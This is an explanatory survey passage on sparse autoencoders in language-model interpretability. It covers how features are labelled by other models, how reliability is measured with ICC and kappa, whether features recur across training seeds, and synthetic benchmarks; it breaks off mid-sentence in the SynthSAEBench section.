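# Measuring the Reliability of Sparse Features and of the Labels Attached to Them

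## How a feature is found and labelled

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the activations stand for and how the model uses them. In one of its most common methods, a small second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks the activations into thousands or millions of simpler units called features. Then a person or, far more often, another language model writes a label for each feature, which is a short description of what the feature responds to.

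Researchers rely on labels to choose which features to inspect by hand, trace through the network, or strengthen or weaken to change the model's behaviour. A feature may not be a reproducible and meaningful unit, or it may be one but have an incorrect label.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single entry in one of those lists of activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several unrelated kinds of context. Collecting the texts on which a neuron's activation is high and looking for what they share therefore often fails to produce a label. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue, so no short label fits it.

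One suspected cause is superposition. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but the interference stays tolerable if only a few features are active at a time.

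A neuron can come to have several meanings even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy calculation. Take a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's next token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs. The group tried several times to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, then gave up and decomposed the activations of an ordinary model instead.

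### The sparse autoencoder

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activations for one token, a vector of $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. In the design of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder is

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

and the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the encoder's output, is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

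Training adjusts both of them to lower a loss, averaged over $N$ activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}_j-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}_j\rVert_1\Big)$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature. Each row measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in one direction, the bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The result $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of $m$ feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. A row of $W_e$ and its bias together determine when one feature switches on. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has one unit-length column per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. Each feature contributes its decoder direction, multiplied by its strength, to the rebuilt activations $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The offset $\mathbf{b}_d$ is the same for every input.

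In the loss, the index $j$ runs through the training vectors. The squared term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds $\mathbf{x}_j$. The term $\lVert\mathbf{f}_j\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature strengths for that vector. Penalizing this sum, with weight $\lambda$, pushes the SAE to use few features at once. The columns of $W_d$ need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the columns to match. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with $k=160$ that applies the limit across a batch of tokens.

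The training loss $\mathcal{L}$ has no term for meaning, so an SAE can rebuild activations well from features that no person could describe. Training again with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) produces a partly different set of features. Bricken and colleagues trained their main SAE, which had 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons, on 8 billion activation vectors. In a test on 100 million tokens, 168 of those features never switched on, and another 292 switched on less than once per million tokens. The group declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

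### One feature, from corpus to score

Suppose feature 1,207 of an SAE activates on measured amounts in instructions, strongly on doses of medicine ("take 200 mg") and more weakly on quantities in recipes ("two teaspoons of"), but nobody knows this yet. The steps below follow the open pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025).

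Researchers first run a corpus through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. In their SAE with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of features were never active in that sample, so they had no activations to base a label on.

The pipeline next selects 40 activating examples at random. These are pieces of text, each 32 tokens long, on which the feature is active. Each random selection of 40 is called a draw. For feature 1,207, a draw from the strongest activations contains only drug leaflets, while a draw from the whole range of activations also includes recipes.

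The explainer, here the language model Llama 3.1 70B, then receives the examples, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a label. It might write "dosages of medicines" if it sees only the leaflets, or "measured amounts in instructions" if it sees the mixed draw.

Last, a scorer, which is again a language model and often the same one, tests the label. It receives the label and a batch of new texts, without the activations, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In one simple scoring method, the label score is the share of correct predictions. Suppose the batch holds 100 unrelated texts and 100 activating ones, 60 from leaflets and 40 from recipes. A scorer that applies the label "dosages of medicines" perfectly accepts the leaflets and rejects everything else. It is wrong only about the 40 recipes, so it gets 160 of the 200 texts right, and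 the label score is 0.80.

### Where the method came from, and where people come in

Automatic labelling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for neurons in the older model GPT-2, then predict from each label alone how active the neuron would be at each token. A label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Paid contractors also wrote and evaluated labels, and GPT-4's labels did worse than the human ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident.

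The first human rating of SAE features on any scale came later in 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Adam Jermyn scored 162 features and neurons blind. He rated 412 bands of activation strength rather than only the strongest examples, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning there. His rubric, with a maximum score of 14, added up his confidence in an interpretation, its fit with the active tokens and with the words the feature promotes, and its specificity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis, and the median feature band scored 12. The gap is large, but it rests on the judgement of one person, who was also an author of the paper.

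Rating by hand is impractical for millions of features. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published the first account of the pipeline described above and put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. One member also labelled 35 features by hand, and the group judged these labels similar to the ones models had written for 350 features. Van der Ben and colleagues and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still use one of the group's scoring methods, in which a model sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

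Human judgments now serve mostly as a standard for checking automatic scorers. Paulo and colleagues asked human evaluators to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted about 700 contexts. The rank correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.69 for the best automatic method and about 0.6 for the next two, so these methods rank labels only roughly as people do. In *C2R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, three annotators did the work of explainer and scorer on 30 features. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, while the resulting scores correlated at 0.74.

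### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it with changes that should not affect the result. Validity is the degree to which the measurement measures what it is meant to measure.

A label can get consistent scores and still be wrong. Suppose a laboratory tests the label "dosages of medicines" for feature 1,207 only on strong activations, which all come from leaflets. Three fresh samples give scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98, but the label is wrong about every recipe in the corpus. More samples of the same kind would never expose the error, because they would also leave out the recipes.

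A score cannot be valid without being reliable. If a feature's score varies widely from draw to draw, a single score reveals little about that feature. This is why van der Ben and colleagues, who study only reliability, treat it as a precondition for any claim of validity. The feature itself can also be unreliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a label is hard to reproduce if the feature stops activating when the same meaning is expressed in other words.

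### Two measures of reliability

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define as the variance of interest divided by the total variance:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. With $k$ scores per feature, the estimate from data is

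$$\mathrm{ICC} \approx \frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_B$ is the mean square between features and $MS_W$ the mean square within them. Take four invented features, each scored on two draws.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each feature's mean lies 0.1 from the overall mean, so $MS_B = 2 \times (4 \times 0.01)/3 \approx 0.027$. Each single score lies 0.1 from its feature's mean, so $MS_W = (8 \times 0.01)/4 = 0.02$. The ICC is $0.0067/0.0467$, or about 0.14. Van der Ben and colleagues rate an ICC under 0.50 as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and 0.75 or more as good. But the average over all four features is 0.70 on both draws, so the scores would look stable in a paper that reported only averages.

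The ICC falls when the features are much alike, even if the measurement is precise, because there is little variance between them to detect. The formula above is also misleading if one scorer is consistently harsher than another. Liljequist and colleagues advise computing one version of the ICC that counts such constant shifts and one that does not, and reporting both when they differ.

For yes-or-no judgements by two raters, plain percentage agreement is hard to interpret. Most features are off on most text, and two raters who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

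$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected if both raters guessed at their usual rates. Say two raters judge whether a label fits each of 100 contexts. Both say yes to 5 and both say no to 85, and each says yes alone to another 5. They agree on 90%. But each says yes a tenth of the time, so chance alone would give $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, and kappa is $0.08/0.18$, about 0.44.

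In *Interrater reliability* (2012), a guide for medical researchers, McHugh regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. She also cites a comparison of how well people and a machine detected abnormal biological samples, in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555, and admits that these two figures would leave a laboratory director unsure what to do. Kappa corrects for chance agreement by assuming that raters guess on every item, independently of each other, which trained raters do not do. She recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa.

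### One score, four possible faults

Suppose feature 1,207 gets a label score of 0.60. The SAE may have combined measured amounts with something unrelated, such as football results, so that no short label could fit. Or the feature may be sound, but the draw contained only leaflets. Or the draw may have been fine, but the explainer wrote "numbers". Or the label may have been right, but the scorer failed to count "a pinch of salt" as a measured amount. The score is the same in all four cases, but each needs a different remedy. Retraining the SAE, for example, would not help if the scorer were at fault.

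Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who present *DECODE*, a system for diagnosing such failures, give two reasons for the difficulty. A low score may reflect a failure of the SAE, the explainer or both, and nobody knows the true label of a feature that an SAE has found by itself. Language models both write the labels and judge them. Without true labels, Kim and colleagues rely on agreement among several explainers, but they acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias.

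A high score does not rule out all four sources of error either. The leaflet test above gave 0.97 because the examples used to write the label and those used to test it had the same gap. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model, trained an SAE on the shuffled model, and put its features through the same automatic labelling. The median score was higher than for the real model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on only one particular token, which makes them very easy to label and score. Even if the labels were correct and the scoring fair, the features would show nothing about what the model had learned, because the shuffling had destroyed it.

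## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

An SAE starts from random weights, so researchers can train it again with a different seed, on the same activations in the same order, and check which features return. This check needs no labels. Many people hoped that SAEs would list the features a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026) that this hope assumes a single such list exists.

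### Matching the features of two SAEs

The features of an SAE have no fixed order. Feature 1,207 in one run may correspond to feature 88 in the next, or to nothing, so the first job is to find counterparts. Most studies compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A common rule treats two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

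There are two usual ways to choose the counterpart. Nearest-match counting takes each feature of the first SAE and finds the most similar feature in the second, even if another feature has already claimed it. One-to-one assignment pairs off all the features so that none has two partners and the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best pairing. Take two invented SAEs with two features each and these cosines:

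| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Nearest-match counting matches both $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$, and both pass the 0.7 threshold. One-to-one assignment pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, because that pairing totals 1.20 and the other totals 1.05. Feature $a_2$ then fails because its match scores only 0.30. This could happen if the first SAE split a feature in two and the second SAE kept it as one.

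In real SAEs, it makes little difference whether features are matched by nearest match or by exact assignment. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of returning features with either rule, and in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* the two rules produced nearly identical sets of matched features. Nearest-match counting is much faster, because the time for an exact assignment grows with the cube of the number of features.

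### Three measures and three results

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. It is the average cosine over the best one-to-one pairing. For two SAEs with $F$ features each and decoder directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$,

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

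where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value makes opposite directions count as a match. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs.

Paulo and Belrose instead count the features that two training runs share. They compute one assignment between the runs' features from the decoder directions and another from the rows of the encoder matrix, which determine when each feature switches on. A feature counts as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

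The reappearance probability, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* introduces, gives every feature its own figure. The group trained $N+1$ SAEs, took one as the anchor, and calculated for each anchor feature $i$

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_{j}\cos\big(\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)},\mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's decoder direction in the anchor, $\mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}$ is direction $j$ in run $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. So $\hat p_i$ is the share of other runs that contain a match. The group calls a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

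All the results in the table come from TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

| Study | Language model | Features per SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share of features that pass the strict rule | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share of features that pass the strict rule | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
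| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Mean reappearance probability over 95 other runs | about 0.75 |

### Why the figures differ

PW-MCC is the average cosine similarity between matched features, so it doesn't measure what fraction of features return. If every matched pair has a cosine of 0.8, PW-MCC is 0.80 and every feature passes the 0.7 threshold. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, PW-MCC is still 0.80, but only half the features pass.

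The strict rule lowers the count further. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one SAE trained on 50 million vectors from Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on the counterpart of 83% of features, but only 29% of features also had both cosines above 0.7. Even 29% may overstate how often features return, because two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about an earlier study that matched features across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same seed.

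The share of features that return also depends on the size of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared portion shrinks as an SAE gets more features, and their largest SAE gave their lowest figure. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in a Gemini SAE with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also used twice as many features at a time. *Unstable Features* reports mixed results. Increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

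Paulo and Belrose found that raising $k$, so that more features are active at once, also lowers agreement, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found the same. Song and colleagues tried six values of $k$ between 20 and 640 and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, which was 20 for Pythia-160M. Their 0.82 is therefore the best result of a search, whereas the other two studies did not choose their settings to maximize agreement.

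The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths, as defined in the previous section, agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a large difference in the same direction. In a penalized SAE with about 62 active features per token, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% in a TopK SAE with 64. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with a PW-MCC of only 0.47 for the penalized type on Pythia-160M. Their penalized SAEs contained many features that rarely fired, and these had similarities near zero, which lowered the average. *Unstable Features* added a term to its training loss to reactivate inactive features, which may explain part of the disagreement, but resolving it would require computing both measures on the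 same SAEs.

### What unstable features respond to

The reappearance probabilities for GPT-2 cluster near 0 and 1. About half the features return in nearly every run, and a tenth return in almost none. The comparisons below include only these two groups, which leaves out more than a third of the features.

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. They also contribute less when they do fire. *Unstable Features* tested this by switching off either $N$ randomly chosen stable features or, to compensate for the difference in frequency, $4N$ unstable ones. Removing the unstable features barely changed how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, while removing the stable ones clearly worsened the reconstruction. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when the reduced reconstructions were fed back into the model.

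Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of labels. Typical labels for unstable features are "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'", whereas stable features have labels such as "reflexive pronouns and words referring to oneself or others". The word "substring" occurs in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. These counts include only labels that scored above 0.7, so the difference is not simply due to bad labelling of unstable features. After seeing 50 labels from each group, marked only as 0 or 1, GPT-5 sorted 100 new labels into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Unstable features have lower label scores overall, and perfect scores are 4.5 times as common among stable features.

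A feature with a good label score may not return when training is repeated. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a feature labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a label about single characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation feature. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

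Song and colleagues tested more systematically whether features with similar directions get similar labels. They sorted matched pairs by cosine, had GPT-4.1 label both features from their ten strongest examples, and then had it rate the labels' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine below 0.113 averaged 1.7, pairs between 0.336 and 0.580 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.580 averaged 8.3. Two features with an intermediate cosine can therefore respond to completely different subjects. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, in which one feature responds to medical topics and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code.

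Frequency also has a strong influence in Song and colleagues' data, where the average cosine similarity of matched features rises from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. They warn that preferring consistent features could lead researchers to overlook rare ones that matter, such as those for minority languages. But frequency doesn't fully explain which features return, since Paulo and Belrose found that many of their unmatched features fired more often than features that returned in every run.

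### Different arrows in the same plane

When a feature fails to return, the new run may still have learned other features that describe the same space. Suppose two arrows start from the centre of a sheet of paper, one pointing east and the other north. You can describe any point on the sheet by how far it lies along each arrow, using negative distances to go backwards. If you rotate both arrows by 45 degrees, they describe every point equally well, but with different numbers. The two pairs of arrows are different bases of the same plane, and nothing about the plane makes either pair the right one.

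An SAE feature's strength is never negative, so an SAE needs at least three feature directions to reach every point on a plane. One training run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a second at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reach every point with at most two active features. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest ones in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, which is below the 0.7 threshold for a match. Comparing individual features would therefore show no matches, even though both sets cover the same plane.

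Whether training favours one set depends on the data. If the activations lie mostly along 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first set can usually rebuild them with one active feature where the second needs two, so pressure towards sparsity favours the first. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, neither set has an advantage and the result depends on the random seed.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. The effective rank of the decoder directions, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread, was 59% to 65% of the available 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for equally large sets of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE captured almost as much of the unstable features in another SAE as the second SAE's own main dimensions did. A simple classifier trained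 to recognize unstable features by their directions in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another.

Unstable features share a region of some 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768. Even 450 dimensions chosen at random would capture 59% of an average vector's squared length, so a high overlap alone would prove little. Stronger evidence is that dimensions from another run capture almost as much of a run's unstable features as the run's own dimensions do.

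The group also built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 returned in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. This shows that sharing a plane is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge it does not show that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

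### How similar are random directions?

Two SAEs that had learned nothing would still have a similarity above zero, because each feature gets to choose its best match from thousands of candidates. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) derives the size of this effect. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The largest of $F$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best match among $F$ random directions therefore has a cosine of about

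$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

For $F=16{,}384$ and $d=768$, the standard deviation is 0.036 and the best match is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.16. The approximation slightly overestimates the best match for numbers of this size.

Song and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-160M have these dimensions, so their PW-MCC of 0.82 is far above chance, as is the 0.47 of their least consistent type. In a space this large, chance matches also won't inflate a count of features above 0.7. In smaller spaces or early in training, an average similarity can be very misleading. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, guards against this by reporting the average matched cosine next to the same figure for two random sets of directions.

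Studies that use such a baseline have found that SAEs reconstruct activations well long before their features become reproducible. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when nearest-match similarity between seeds was still indistinguishable from chance. Similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. In one layer of the larger model Pythia-410M, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value after enough training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same delay in SAEs trained with little computing power on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while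 decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

Liu also found that restarting features that have stopped firing, a common technique in SAE training, raised the similarity between seeds only temporarily. Similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without the technique. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have wrongly reported excellent reproducibility.

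Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature reproducibility, though they did not use a random baseline. With 5 million training vectors from Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference trained on 500 million, but only 2% of features passed the strict rule. With 50 million vectors, 29% passed. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's features would return in a second run.

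However, two SAEs can beat the random baseline without sharing any features. The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. If a model's activations mostly occupy 200 of its 768 dimensions, two SAEs with random directions within those 200 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.31, nearly double the chance level the formula gives.

### Defect or expected ambiguity?

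Song and colleagues regard instability as a defect that better design can largely remove, and want every new SAE method to report its consistency. They support this with a theorem about sparse codes. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds its training data perfectly, that the data cover enough combinations of features, and that no two different lists of strengths, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same activations. Then any two such SAEs have the same features, up to order and scale.

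The last condition is very hard to meet. The theorem's guarantee applies with $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples, which is about $10^{133}$ for Song and colleagues' SAE with 16,384 features and $k=20$. They trained it on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may well be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the condition on a real model, and they treat their high PW-MCC as evidence of approximate consistency only.

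Several other groups are trying to reduce the instability by changing how SAEs are trained. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes it to the encoder, which has to compute all the feature strengths in one step and often gets them slightly wrong. Its method instead solves for the best feature strengths for each training example separately before every decoder update, which raised agreement between seeds on vision and language models. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the size of the SAE's weights. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the features a fixed order and reports better consistency than a related design.

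Paulo and Belrose instead see an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a list of what the model uses. The training loss has many local minima, and the seed determines which one a run ends up in. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* further argues that the objective can reward different sets of features, even with unlimited data, because each feature that training selects changes what remains for the others to explain. If so, a better optimizer would not make repeated runs find the same features.

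Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs with the same objective will converge on the same features if there is enough data, if training reaches the best solution, and if all the best solutions contain the same features. More data and better training can help meet the first two conditions, but only a different objective can help meet the third.

*Unstable Features* increased training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first and then settled at about 8%. This suggests that much of the disagreement between short runs came from stopping too early. The rest looks like a property of the objective, at least for that type of SAE.

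The penalized SAEs, which use a different objective, were very stable in the same study but reconstructed GPT-2's activations less well than TopK SAEs, explaining 83% of the variance rather than 89%. Agreement between runs also has little value if the method merely imposes it. Using the same seed twice, for example, makes every feature return. In the example of the plane, a rule that the first arrow must always point east would make the three arrows perfectly reproducible but no more meaningful.

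The same group found one way to avoid the loss in reconstruction. It pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, started a new SAE from the 16,384 features that returned most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But during training, some features drifted towards directions that return less often. Unstable directions evidently help reconstruction, even if no particular one is necessary.

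## Tests against known features and random controls

A feature that returns in every training run may still be wrong, because several SAEs can make the same mistake. Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so researchers rely on two indirect tests. They can test the SAE itself by building artificial activations from features they choose, training an SAE on them, and counting how many of those features it finds. They can also replace part of the usual setup with random values and rerun the usual tests, which mainly checks the scores people use to judge SAEs. If a score barely drops, it does not depend much on the part they replaced.

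### Artificial activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. They then generated activation vectors by

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random positive strength. On average, 20 features are active at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active, a match that nobody could arrange for a real model. A true feature counts as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it. The formula in the previous section puts the best chance match at only about 0.40 here, so luck cannot explain a recovered feature.

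The group measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert_2^2}$$

It compared TopK SAEs with three other types. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so the number of active features per input can vary. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. In a Matryoshka SAE, each nested subset of features must reconstruct the activations on its own.

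When all features were equally common ($p_i=0.00625$), TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to settle on some other decomposition.

They also tried a long-tailed setting, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. Feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

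These percentages give equal weight to a feature that fires three times in a million inputs and one that fires sixty thousand times. In this distribution, the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about $1-10^{-4.3q}$ of all activations. If the recovered features are the most common ones, TopK's 43% covers nearly 99% of activations, so it missed only very rare features, though a researcher may be looking for one of those. Under the same assumption, the 7 to 9% that the other types recovered covers 50 to 59% of activations, which is a failure even by this measure.

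Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features fire independently, unlike those in real networks, and argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. Correlations between features would plausibly make the task harder, but the crowding in their artificial space may already make it harder than in a real model. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of about 0.4 to it, and real models have far more dimensions in which to keep features apart.

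### SynthSAEBench

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger and less crowded artificial model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B would produce the same average. Most of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent never fire together. Features across the whole model are weakly correlated, and about 34 are active at a time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real models presumably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

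One of the benchmark's measures is PW-MCC, the average matched cosine, with the true directions in place of a second SAE. Another treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. Precision $P$ is the share of its activations that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the true feature's activations that it catches, and

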